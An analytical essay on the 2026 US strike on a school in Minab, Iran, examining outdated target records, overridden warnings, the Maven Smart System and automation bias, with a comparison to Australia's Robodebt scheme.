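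The analysts had a sensible reason for this order. A mobile missile launcher can leave its position within an hour, and a missile aimed at its old position is wasted, whereas a naval base does not move. But this order ranks records by how likely the missile is to miss, not by the danger to civilians. An attacker who relies on an old record of a launcher in the desert will probably just waste a missile, but a strike based on an old record of a building in a town can kill everyone who has moved in since. To protect civilians, analysts would have started with the oldest records of buildings in populated places.

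The priorities also conflicted. The base in Minab ranked too low for anyone to update its record, yet it was on the list for the first morning, and missiles hit it about an hour after the war began. A strike on a fixed site that is not urgent enough to check could usually wait a day or two. The Guard's navy could threaten ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which may have been a reason to hurry, but then the base's record arguably should have been among the first that analysts updated.

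A United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran suggested another reason for urgency. It wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried in The Jerusalem Post. None of the leaks described here from the Pentagon's investigation mentions a commander. If the mission is right, planners may have combined recent intelligence about the commander with very old intelligence about the building.

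### A warning that a senior officer could override

The software for developing targets automatically displayed warnings on old records. Senior officers received messages that the intelligence behind the list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", according to CNN's sources, quoted in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026). Both the central database, MIDB, and its unfinished replacement, MARS, marked the information as needing an update before use. Senior officers had to approve every target before it went on a strike list, and they approved these despite the warnings.

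They did so for "expediency", according to the sources quoted in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of CNN's three sources said the decision directly contributed to the strike on the school. No officer has publicly confirmed the sources' account, and the Pentagon has neither confirmed nor denied it. The account fits the independent evidence that the record was old, but no independent evidence shows what the officers saw on their screens or why they went ahead.

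An officer who sees a warning of this kind still decides what to do about the problem, whereas a block would keep the target off the list until someone entered new evidence. The difference matters most when time is short. Suppose a command has 1,000 proposed targets, 400 of them carry a warning, and each of those takes an analyst three hours to re-check. Twenty analysts working 12-hour days can re-check 80 a day. If the war starts in two days, they will finish 160 and leave 240 unchecked.

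If the system blocks unchecked targets, the commander has 760 targets on the first morning and must either tell his superiors that the other 240 have to wait or ask for three more days. Either way, the people who set the date learn that the analysts needed more time. If the system only gives a warning that he can override, he has all 1,000 targets, though the analysts have done no more work, and his superiors may never learn that nobody checked 240 of them.

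Warnings are also less useful when there are many of them. If almost every old file carries one, an officer learns little from the warning on any particular file, and it is easiest to dismiss them all at once. CNN's sources did not say how many targets carried a warning, or whether officers overrode the warnings individually or in bulk. Those details would affect how much blame the officers deserve, because dismissing one warning about a building in a town is different from approving a list on which every entry was flagged.

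There are good arguments for letting someone override a warning. Most old records of fixed military sites are probably still right, and a strict block could leave an enemy's air defences standing because nobody had updated a radar's file. As a compromise, a named officer could override warnings one target at a time and write down the reason. Similarly, a command already needs a waiver to exceed the Joint Chiefs' 90-day limit on images.

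The picture of people playing in the courtyard dates from December 2025, so it was less than 90 days old on 28 February and met that standard, at least as it stood in 2015. Yet the Pentagon's own report lists out-of-date imagery among the causes, according to Bloomberg's account in Crust News. Either the analyst who estimated the harm used an older image, or nobody made an estimate for that building, or the analyst studied the surroundings and did not question the building itself. The published reports don't show which of these happened.

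### Whether anyone vetted the target

The warnings called for vetting, a vote by the intelligence agencies that a commander may skip. It is unclear whether the agencies ever voted on the school. The word "re-vetted" implies someone had vetted the site before, perhaps many years ago, but officials may have used it loosely with reporters. No account mentions a vote or names an agency that took part.

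Each of the three possibilities would point to a different fault. If the agencies voted when the building still belonged to the base, their approval was correct at the time but had since expired, and staff should have sent the target back for review once its intelligence passed the command's age limit. If the command skipped the vote, it took a risk that the Joint Chiefs allow but advise against. If the agencies voted in early 2026, at least one of them must have agreed without looking carefully at a recent picture.

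The second possibility fits the leaks best, because a command that was, to save time, overriding requests to re-vet its targets is unlikely to have been holding a full round of votes. This is an inference, and the unpublished report could prove it wrong. The US official who spoke to the Associated Press mentioned only possible systematic shortfalls in analysis and review.

A civilian-harm specialist could also have raised a doubt, but none reviewed the site before the strike, according to officials Bloomberg interviewed. Central Command, which ran the US campaign, had only one such specialist left by then. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites former officers and others who faulted the people who had built the target lists over the years. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also blamed heavy reliance on the Maven Smart System, which the next section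 examines.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces were ordered in the last days of February to launch an extensive assault, and they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Erfan's summary of the Bloomberg investigation. NATO struck just over 900 targets in 78 days against Yugoslavia, and Israel averaged 429 a day in its first five weeks in Gaza, though the three forces may not have counted targets in the same way.

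On the published evidence, this was a matter of tempo rather than a quota. The text of the order has not been published, and the figure of 1,000 describes what the force did. If the order demanded 1,000 targets, it set a severe quota. CNN's sources come closest to suggesting a demand for numbers when they describe a rush to provide targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*). That resembles the looser pressure that Israeli officers reported.

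The strike rate can't show how long staff spent on each target, since they may have prepared many targets years earlier. Analysts were probably limited more by the time they had to update the files between the decision to attack and the attack itself. The United States and Israel started the war, so Washington had at least some control over the length of that period. It could have waited another week, or opened with a shorter list and left the doubtful fixed sites for later. But a delay would have risked losing surprise, and a smaller first strike would have given the enemy time to move ships and commanders out of their bases.

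Tempo does explain why a record that had been wrong for ten years became dangerous that day. The error harmed no one while nobody planned to bomb the base. Once planners wanted more than 1,000 targets at once, they drew on records they might not have used in a smaller campaign, and they gave the analysts too little time to correct the records.

### The review that Central Command did not order

After a strike, US analysts assess the damage in up to three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

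For Minab, analysts finished the first two stages within a week and concluded that the United States was responsible, three unnamed sources told CNN. As of early July nobody had ordered the third stage, which the sources called unprecedented for such a noteworthy strike. One of them blamed politics and thought the Pentagon's leaders did not want another embarrassing assessment. The year before, a third-stage DIA assessment had found that US strikes had not "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, which contradicted President Trump, and DIA's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job.

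A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying the Pentagon had opened a separate investigation that was meant to replace the third stage and be independent of every agency involved in the strike. This argument has some merit, because DIA had supplied the outdated record and would have been reviewing its own mistake. But Central Command had the same conflict of interest, since it had used that record to produce the coordinates, and the Pentagon gave Central Command control of the findings.

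A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a version of the report in April, but Central Command kept it. The US official said the delay was for further study, because the failures went back years and may have involved several layers. Cohen's sources also said that the command had "locked down" the interviews with people involved in the strike, and only a handful of officers could see them. The command was still bombing Iran, and the officers choosing the next targets could have used what the interviews contained.

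In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) and other reports described letters in which members of Congress demanded the findings. Some two dozen Democratic senators signed one of the letters. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the armed services and intelligence committees, also said that Congress had not received enough information and that he expected a full report.

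On 15 October Bloomberg reported that advisers to Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had told staff to withhold the report until at least after the congressional elections of 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) quotes a policy analyst who thought the administration did not want to remind voters of the dead children. By early December, nine months after the strike, the Pentagon had apparently not published it. By comparison, the government took 11 weeks to publicly explain the Belgrade bombing to Congress, and the Pentagon accepted responsibility within a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

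### What the government has said

In March Trump said that Iran had carried out the strike. Two unnamed people cited in Lowell's *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* said the claim came from an early US intelligence assessment that the missile looked Iranian, and that the agencies dropped this assessment almost immediately. Trump then suggested that Iran had Tomahawks too, and later that he did not know enough about the matter.

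His statements have changed several times since. In June he said "Mistakes are made. War is nasty," and that nobody had done it on purpose. That summer he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been the cause, but he doubted that anyone could ever reach a conclusion and suggested that images of missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

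Hegseth has said less. In March he said that "we never target civilians", and in the summer he promised the report "when the appropriate time is right". Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, came closest to an official admission when he told a House committee in May that his staff had matched the school to a US strike. The administration had still not directly accepted blame when the UN mission reported in September, according to the Associated Press's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

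Hegseth's defence may be true, but it does not address the main dispute, which is over how much American officers should have done to find out what the building was. Nobody with knowledge of the investigation has claimed that an officer knowingly bombed a school full of children.

### The legal argument over feasible precautions

The United States accepts the duty to do what is feasible to verify a target. Its Law of War Manual, quoted in Lawfare, treats a school as a civilian object unless the available information, evaluated in good faith, indicates a military use. An American lawyer defending the strike would argue from this wording that the officers had a file from their own intelligence agency labelling the building as part of a naval base, that they had no reason to think the agency was lying, and that a commander preparing more than 1,000 strikes cannot personally inspect each building.

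If CNN's sources are right, the warnings badly weaken this defence, because it is hard to argue that officers evaluated the information in good faith when their own software had flagged it as too old to use without another check. The warnings might also trigger the presumption that a doubtful building is civilian, although they concerned the age of the record and did not mention a school.

Verification was also feasible, since the school was visible to satellites and its changes had been visible for about eight years. Just Security treats the failure to verify as a violation separate from the attack on a civilian building. Human Rights Watch (2026) likewise argued that the error "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The 2019 note strengthens their case because the government already had the correct information and could have found it without a new photograph.

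The command had thousands of target records and did not know in advance which one was wrong. An analyst can check one school in a few minutes, but the fair measure is the time needed to check every record. This is the best defence of the command, and it would excuse a good deal if Iran had attacked first. It is a weaker excuse here because the force helped choose the date of the war and could have left the unchecked fixed sites off the first day's list.

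A breach of the duty to take precautions is not automatically a war crime. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* adds that gross failures to verify a target can be evidence that the attacker acted intentionally or recklessly. Lawyers disagree over whether recklessness is enough for a war crime. Just Security applies the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's founding treaty, which requires intent and knowledge, and finds that a mistake based on an old database falls well short. The UN mission used a lower threshold and concluded that the United States had acted "wilfully", which it took to include recklessness (quoted in Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*).

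On that basis the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray, and found that US forces had aimed at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible.

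The two analyses also had different evidence available. Just Security's appeared in March, before anyone had reported that commanders received warnings. It argued that commanders would be hard to hold responsible without evidence that someone had warned them specifically of the error. Four months later, CNN reported that officers had been warned that the intelligence was old, but not that this building was a school. Such a warning called for more caution with a cluster of buildings in a town than with an isolated warehouse, where the risk to civilians was small, so what the officers knew about the surroundings would matter a great deal in any trial.

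Iran also had a legal duty to take feasible precautions for civilians under its control. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, notes that the authorities may have breached it by allowing a school beside a base that an enemy was likely to attack. The criticism is reasonable, but a breach by Iran would not release the attacker from the duty to check what it was hitting.

Just Security considers a charge of dereliction of duty under US military law more realistic for individual Americans than a war-crimes prosecution. A prosecutor would have to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to carry it out. That may be difficult when one analyst recorded the change in the wrong tool, others ran out of time to update the file, and a senior officer approved the target despite a warning. The senior officer looks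 most exposed to the charge, but only if the order to hurry left them free to refuse.

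## The Maven Smart System: can software catch old records?

According to the Bloomberg investigation, some Central Command staff expected the Maven Smart System to alert them if the intelligence on Minab was out of date. US forces use this software to find targets, rank them and assign weapons. Other people familiar with the bombing campaign think that more software of this kind could have saved the school. Whether software can catch old records also matters for future wars, because nine days after the strike the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent programme with its own budget.

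### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017, when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over as the main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the resulting platform as a single map that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more.

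Suppose a drone films a missile launcher leaving a shed. A computer-vision model, software trained to recognise objects in pictures, draws a yellow box around the launcher. An analyst checks the label and a user selects the launcher as a target. Maven then lists the aircraft and missiles that could hit it and ranks them by time, distance and fuel. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said staff used to do this across eight or nine systems, moving detections between them by hand.

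A fixed site such as a naval base usually gets onto a target list through stored records. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, which reprints a Washington Post investigation, Maven suggested targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. It is not publicly known whether Maven suggested the school. A former senior defence official told the Post that it would be surprising if the building had not already been on a list. If it was already listed, Maven was passing on an old record, and its image recognition probably had little to do with the error.

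Maven also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Until 2026 the model was Claude, made by Anthropic. Claude scanned and summarised documents, as Semafor describes, and users could also type in questions about the battlefield. In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to lift its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

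Reports disagree about whether Claude does more than this. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, and Air Force Times reports that it ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. But The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* says Claude does not directly create targets and only helps identify points of interest. Some of the stronger claims probably confuse Claude with Maven.

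People still make the formal decisions. After the standard legal review, an officer, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves each target. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper. But they mostly see what the software shows them, so their decisions can be no more accurate than the records it uses.

### Speed and staffing

The best-known evidence of Maven's efficiency comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began in 2020. Probasco (2024) studied the exercises for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Her report, *Building the Tech Coalition*, found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had relied on more than 2,000 staff.

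A hundredfold reduction in staff is impressive, even if the two headcounts are not quite comparable. But urgent targets mostly move, and the hard part is reaching them in time, so the result provides little evidence about long-standing lists of buildings. An exercise also provides no way to discover afterwards that one of the targets was really a school.

An unnamed official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* said that computer vision made targeting ten times faster and that language models made it another five times faster. No published test supports either figure.

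The counts from the Iran war are more reliable. The White House total comes from the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, and the averages are calculated from the totals.

| Period of the war | Targets struck by US forces | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| First 12 days | 5,500 | about 460 |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | about 340 |

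The pace fell after the first day, as one would expect if planners had prepared the opening list over many years and staff had to find more of the later targets during the fighting.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. John Hamre's figure of 2,000 strikes a night in 1991 makes that doubtful as a general claim. Hamre counted strikes, not targets, but very large attacks clearly predate the software. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, credits Maven with supporting almost all of 13,500 US strikes in Iran. "Supporting" could mean anything from finding the target to displaying it on a map.

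### How often the software is right

In 2021 an experimental Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, but its confidence score was 90 per cent. "It was confidently wrong," said Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the data the Air Force had used to train it. The false confidence did more harm than the low accuracy, because analysts know to check everything when a tool's scores are accurately low, but when wrong answers score 90, busy analysts will check other things first.

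Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The figures don't show whether Maven mostly missed objects, which would leave a tank undetected, or mostly mislabelled them, which could lead to the bombing of a bus labelled as a tank.

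Both sets of figures are now out of date. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the 2023–24 exercises, which is likely given how fast AI has advanced, but gives no new accuracy rate. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a comparable test from 2025 or 2026. Outsiders therefore don't know how accurate Maven was when the Iran war began.

Even a current figure would not settle the argument over Minab, because these tests measure whether software can recognise objects such as tanks. The error at Minab was in a record that described a school as part of a naval base. Software could label every vehicle in the town correctly and still pass that record on.

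A different kind of evidence comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's computer vision in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts:

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
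| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths matches the rise in strikes. Deaths per strike went up by about a third, but in samples this small, chance alone could easily explain a change from one in seven to one in five. President Trump had also relaxed the rules for strikes in part of Somalia shortly before Maven arrived, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The figures are fair evidence against the claim that Maven made the strikes safer, but they can't show that it made them more dangerous.

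### How readily people follow a machine's advice

Software's mistakes do less harm if its users notice them. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people do notice, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

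In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been tested extensively or was still in training, and whether its advice was right.

People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They deferred most to a human analyst with extensive training, but if the adviser was still in training, they preferred the AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of it, while people who knew a little relied on it too much. This overreliance levelled off among those who knew most.

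However, the participants barely beat chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. People have good reason to take advice on a task they can't do, so the study may overstate how far a trained analyst would defer.

In a newer study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of rounds, against 23 per cent for the others. They were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively.

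The researchers conclude that cadets are less prone to over-reliance and suggest that military education may be the reason. A simpler explanation is that the cadets had better reason to trust their own answers, because they got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right and the comparison group got 52 per cent. The cadets might defer as much as the comparison group did on a task they found hard, such as judging the function of a foreign building from above.

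Both experiments mainly test what Kahn and colleagues call errors of commission, in which someone follows bad advice. The Bloomberg account of Minab describes an error of omission, in which people do nothing because no alert has appeared. The aircraft task can't measure how often that happens, because participants never have to notice a missing warning. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied more on a consistently accurate aid than on one whose accuracy varied. If this holds for targeting staff, improving Maven would also make them less likely to question a record it had not flagged.

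### Who or what failed at Minab

Semafor's sources blamed the people behind the target lists. They said AI was unlikely to have made this error because software could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search.

They also said that in the last day or two before a strike, human reviewers normally look over the targets and, if they notice anything odd, ask for computer vision to compare the images in detail. The software is therefore used only after a person has become suspicious. Semafor points out that reviewers who had not compared the images had little reason to be suspicious. Even if the sources are right that software could detect the change, reviewers following this procedure would still have missed it.

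Bloomberg's sources included over-reliance on AI among the causes. Erfan, a partisan newsletter writer who summarises the article, reports that Maven had helped staff do in minutes what used to take hours, and that some at Central Command expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not. In the headline, Erfan writes that the Pentagon blames AI, which goes further than the officials did, because they also blamed old records, old images and staff cuts.

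Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Its claim about the data is reasonable, since the Defense Intelligence Agency kept the record. But if neither the company nor the software was supposed to identify deficiencies, someone should have told the staff who were relying on Maven to do so. The public does not know what the contract required or what users learned in training.

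After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that can "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target". It is also meant to flag errors that human reviewers have missed. Companies should improve their products after an accident, so the addition was not an admission of fault, but it does show that Palantir considers such a check feasible and within Maven's scope. By November the company was emphasising civilian protection in its sales pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

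Bloomberg's account is harder to reconcile with CNN's, in which software produced warnings and senior officers overrode them. The New Arab relays that the warnings were part of the Pentagon's "target-development platform". If that platform was separate from Maven, some staff may have been waiting for Maven to raise an alert that their superiors had already dismissed on the other system. If the platform was Maven, the staff must have expected more than a warning that the record was old, such as an alert that the building looked like a school. The published accounts do not establish whether the platform was Maven.

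The two sides partly agree. Nobody has produced evidence that AI mistook the school for a military building, and the wrong label was already years old when the strike happened. Semafor's sources are therefore right about where the error came from. But their account, published in March, six months before Bloomberg's, does not address the possibility that people checked less because they had Maven.

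### What software would need to notice an old record

Software can detect a mismatch only if it has something to compare the record with. Several kinds of evidence might have worked at Minab:

| Evidence | Situation before the strike |
| --- | --- |
| The age of the intelligence | Databases displayed warnings, but officers overrode them |
| Satellite images from before and after the building became a school | Both existed, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for a comparison |
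| The analyst's note from 2019 | It was in a tool with no link to the target database |
| Public maps, websites and business listings | They showed a school, but there is no report of an automatic check |

A record's age is the easiest sign of error to measure, but it is a crude one. An edit can give an old remark a new date, and most old records of military bases are still correct.

Comparing two images can reveal a change only if one was taken before it and the other after. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the walls, the separate entrances and the playground were in place. Software that compared a 2019 image with one from 2026 would have found little change in the school itself. It needed an image from 2013 or earlier, ideally the one the analyst had used to label the building.

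A better method would be to check whether a single recent image fits the description in the record. Even the seven-year-old image, if it was clear, should have shown the public entrances, sports field and painted walls that Just Security lists. But military bases have sports fields too, so this check would also flag many correct records.

The easiest way to catch old records may be to check them against public information. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times, according to The Decoder, that software could automatically compare targets with services such as Google Maps and send any discrepancy to a person for review. This would have worked well for a school with its own website, but it would work less well for an unmapped clinic in a poor rural district. An enemy could also list a barracks as a school.

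Catching the 2019 note required only a link between the tool that held it and the target database, not advanced software. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. Maven combines many sources, but no published account shows whether this tool was one of them.

Even a good detector would leave people with a lot of work. Suppose a target database holds 10,000 fixed sites, of which 200 have become civilian buildings. The software catches 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Analysts then have 670 flagged records to check, of which 180 are real errors and 490 are false alarms. If 20 analysts can re-check 80 records a day, as in the earlier example, they need a little over eight days.

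| Method | Records to re-check | Time for 20 analysts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Re-check everything | 10,000 | 125 days |
| Re-check the 40 per cent with an age warning | 4,000 | 50 days |
| Re-check what the detector flags | 670 | about 8 days |

These numbers are invented, but they show why such software is worth having. About one alert in four would be right, often enough for analysts to keep taking alerts seriously. The 20 errors the detector missed would become more dangerous if staff took the lack of an alert as proof that a record was sound.

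Eight days is also too long if the war starts in two. Palantir's new function could help a command check the most worrying records first, but no test results are public, and it is unclear whether officers can override the function's findings. If they can, a commander in a hurry could dismiss its findings as easily as the age warnings.

### When software speeds up strikes more than checks

Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. Maven's main achievement is to reduce the time spent gathering data. Whether this makes strikes safer depends on how commanders use the time saved.

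Suppose an analyst spends a ten-hour day on one target, with 9 hours 42 minutes of gathering and 18 minutes of analysis. Software then cuts the gathering to a tenth, or about 58 minutes. The commander could ask for any of these:

| Targets per day | Analysis time for each |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | about 9 hours |
| 8 | about 17 minutes |
| 10 | about 2 minutes |

With one target a day, the analyst has time to look for recent images, search for nearby schools and phone someone who knows the town. At eight a day, each target still gets almost the same analysis, so the share of mistakes should stay about the same, but the analyst will approve eight times as many wrong targets. Going from eight to ten takes away almost all the time for thinking, though the increase looks small to a commander.

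Some evidence suggests checking did not keep up in Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that planners added hundreds of locations to the target set in the last weeks before the war, and one person familiar with the process said the volume could have overwhelmed the staff who update the records. Three people who know the vetting system said older targets may not have had a fresh check. But a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. This makes it less certain that the command skipped vetting at Minab, though the official was describing normal practice, not this case.

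The military was also short of people who could use the extra time well. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on Maven, told the same newspaper that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely fill the posts. He supports the use of AI but told Semafor there was a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

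## Outside war: Australian debt notices and US immigration arrests

Australia's government also used software to do in bulk what its staff had once done by hand. From 2015 to 2019, a scheme known as Robodebt compared tax records with welfare records and billed hundreds of thousands of people for benefits the government claimed they should not have received. Many of the bills were wrong. In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses databases and address-scoring software to find people to deport, and is reportedly under pressure to arrest 3,000 people a day. If old records, limited review and numerical goals cause errors in air campaigns, they should cause similar errors in these programs, where the people affected are usually alive and can dispute them.

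### How Robodebt calculated a debt

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, examined the scheme. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the overview from its report. Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight, so people can get help in the fortnights when they have no work. The tax office's data showed only what an employer had paid over a longer period, often a whole year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, divided that total evenly among the fortnights. If the averaged income was high enough to reduce the benefit, the department treated the difference as an overpayment.

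Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims unemployment benefit from January to June, and truthfully reports no earnings for those months. If her employer gave the whole tax year as her period of employment, the software spreads the A$26,000 over 26 fortnights and treats her as earning A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

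| | What happened | What the software assumed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income per fortnight, July to December | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Income per fortnight, January to June | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight, January to June | A$500 | A$500 |
| Overpayment over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the bill to A$6,435. She was entitled to every dollar she received.

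The tax record in this example is accurate, because she did earn A$26,000 that year. The mistake is using a yearly total to estimate what she earned in each fortnight. If her employer had given the exact dates, the software would have spread the money over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt, but employers did not have to give dates more precise than the tax year. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the commission, explains in Austaxpolicy that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

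In 2014, before the scheme began, the department's own analysis found that just over 95 per cent of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff had worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some may have differed by only a few dollars, so this does not mean that 95 per cent of the people owed nothing, but it should have stopped anyone from sending out bills based on averaging alone.

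### Twenty thousand letters a week

Before Robodebt, the department treated a mismatch between the two sets of records as a reason to investigate. Each year staff chose about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department treated the mismatch as evidence of a debt, and recipients had to go online and explain earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. If they did not reply, the system averaged their income and raised a debt. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its staff had previously reviewed in a year.

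The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website. It sent the letters to the postal or online address it had on file, but former recipients had often moved or stopped checking their accounts. In the 2015 pilots, about 60 per cent of people did not respond. By late January 2017 the department had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those in the online scheme.

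An old address removed the only check that might have caught a false debt, although it did not create the debt itself. Outdated records on the embassy in Belgrade had much the same effect. The department also used old matched data that its own rules required it to destroy, according to the Attorney-General's Department.

The department answered its critics by saying that about 80 per cent of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had resulted in a debt. That is poor evidence of accuracy, because a letter that never arrived could also result in a debt. The share fell to about 52 per cent under a revised version of the scheme.

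In 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, restored a manual step before the department calculated any debt by averaging. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52 to 66 per cent of its debt calculations. An officer who divides the same yearly total by the number of fortnights will get the same wrong answer as the software.

### The savings target

The government expected a 2015 budget package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. The department planned to review 866,857 possible overpayments from three past tax years. At the old rate of 20,000 a year, that would have taken 43 years. The commission concluded that the government could not have made the promised savings without averaging.

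This explicit numerical goal worked differently from a quota on individual officers. It did most of its harm when officials designed the scheme, because they needed a method cheap enough to apply to hundreds of thousands of people. The estimate was also too optimistic. It treated a mismatch as a likely overpayment and did not account for staff having already reviewed the worst 20,000 files from each year, which had probably yielded most of the money.

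The commission's figures show how far the scheme fell short:

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Savings budgeted, 2014–15 to 2021–22 | A$4.772 billion |
| Savings delivered | A$406 million |
| Cost of running, suspending and winding back the scheme | A$971 million |
| Repaid to about 381,000 people | A$746 million |
| Debts written off | A$1.751 billion |

The scheme therefore cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. A Senate committee reported in *Accountability and justice* that about 433,000 people had illegitimate debts. That count includes some people who had been overpaid and did owe money, because the government cancelled every debt that relied even partly on averaging.

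### The warnings that officials set aside

Lawyers identified the central flaw before the scheme existed, and others kept finding it:

| Date | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was needed |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging was not enough evidence of a debt | The government did not appeal, and kept averaging other people's income |
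| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice found that averaging was not permissible | Officials never had the draft completed or acted on it |
| March 2019 | Government lawyers found no basis in law for it | Officials took five months to prepare a request for the Solicitor-General's opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General agreed with the critics | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

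Officials said they used averaging only as a last resort, when a recipient had not supplied better information. A welfare agency does need a way to deal with people who will not answer, and recipients knew their earnings better than the department did. But the department had to show that a debt existed, and an unanswered letter is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

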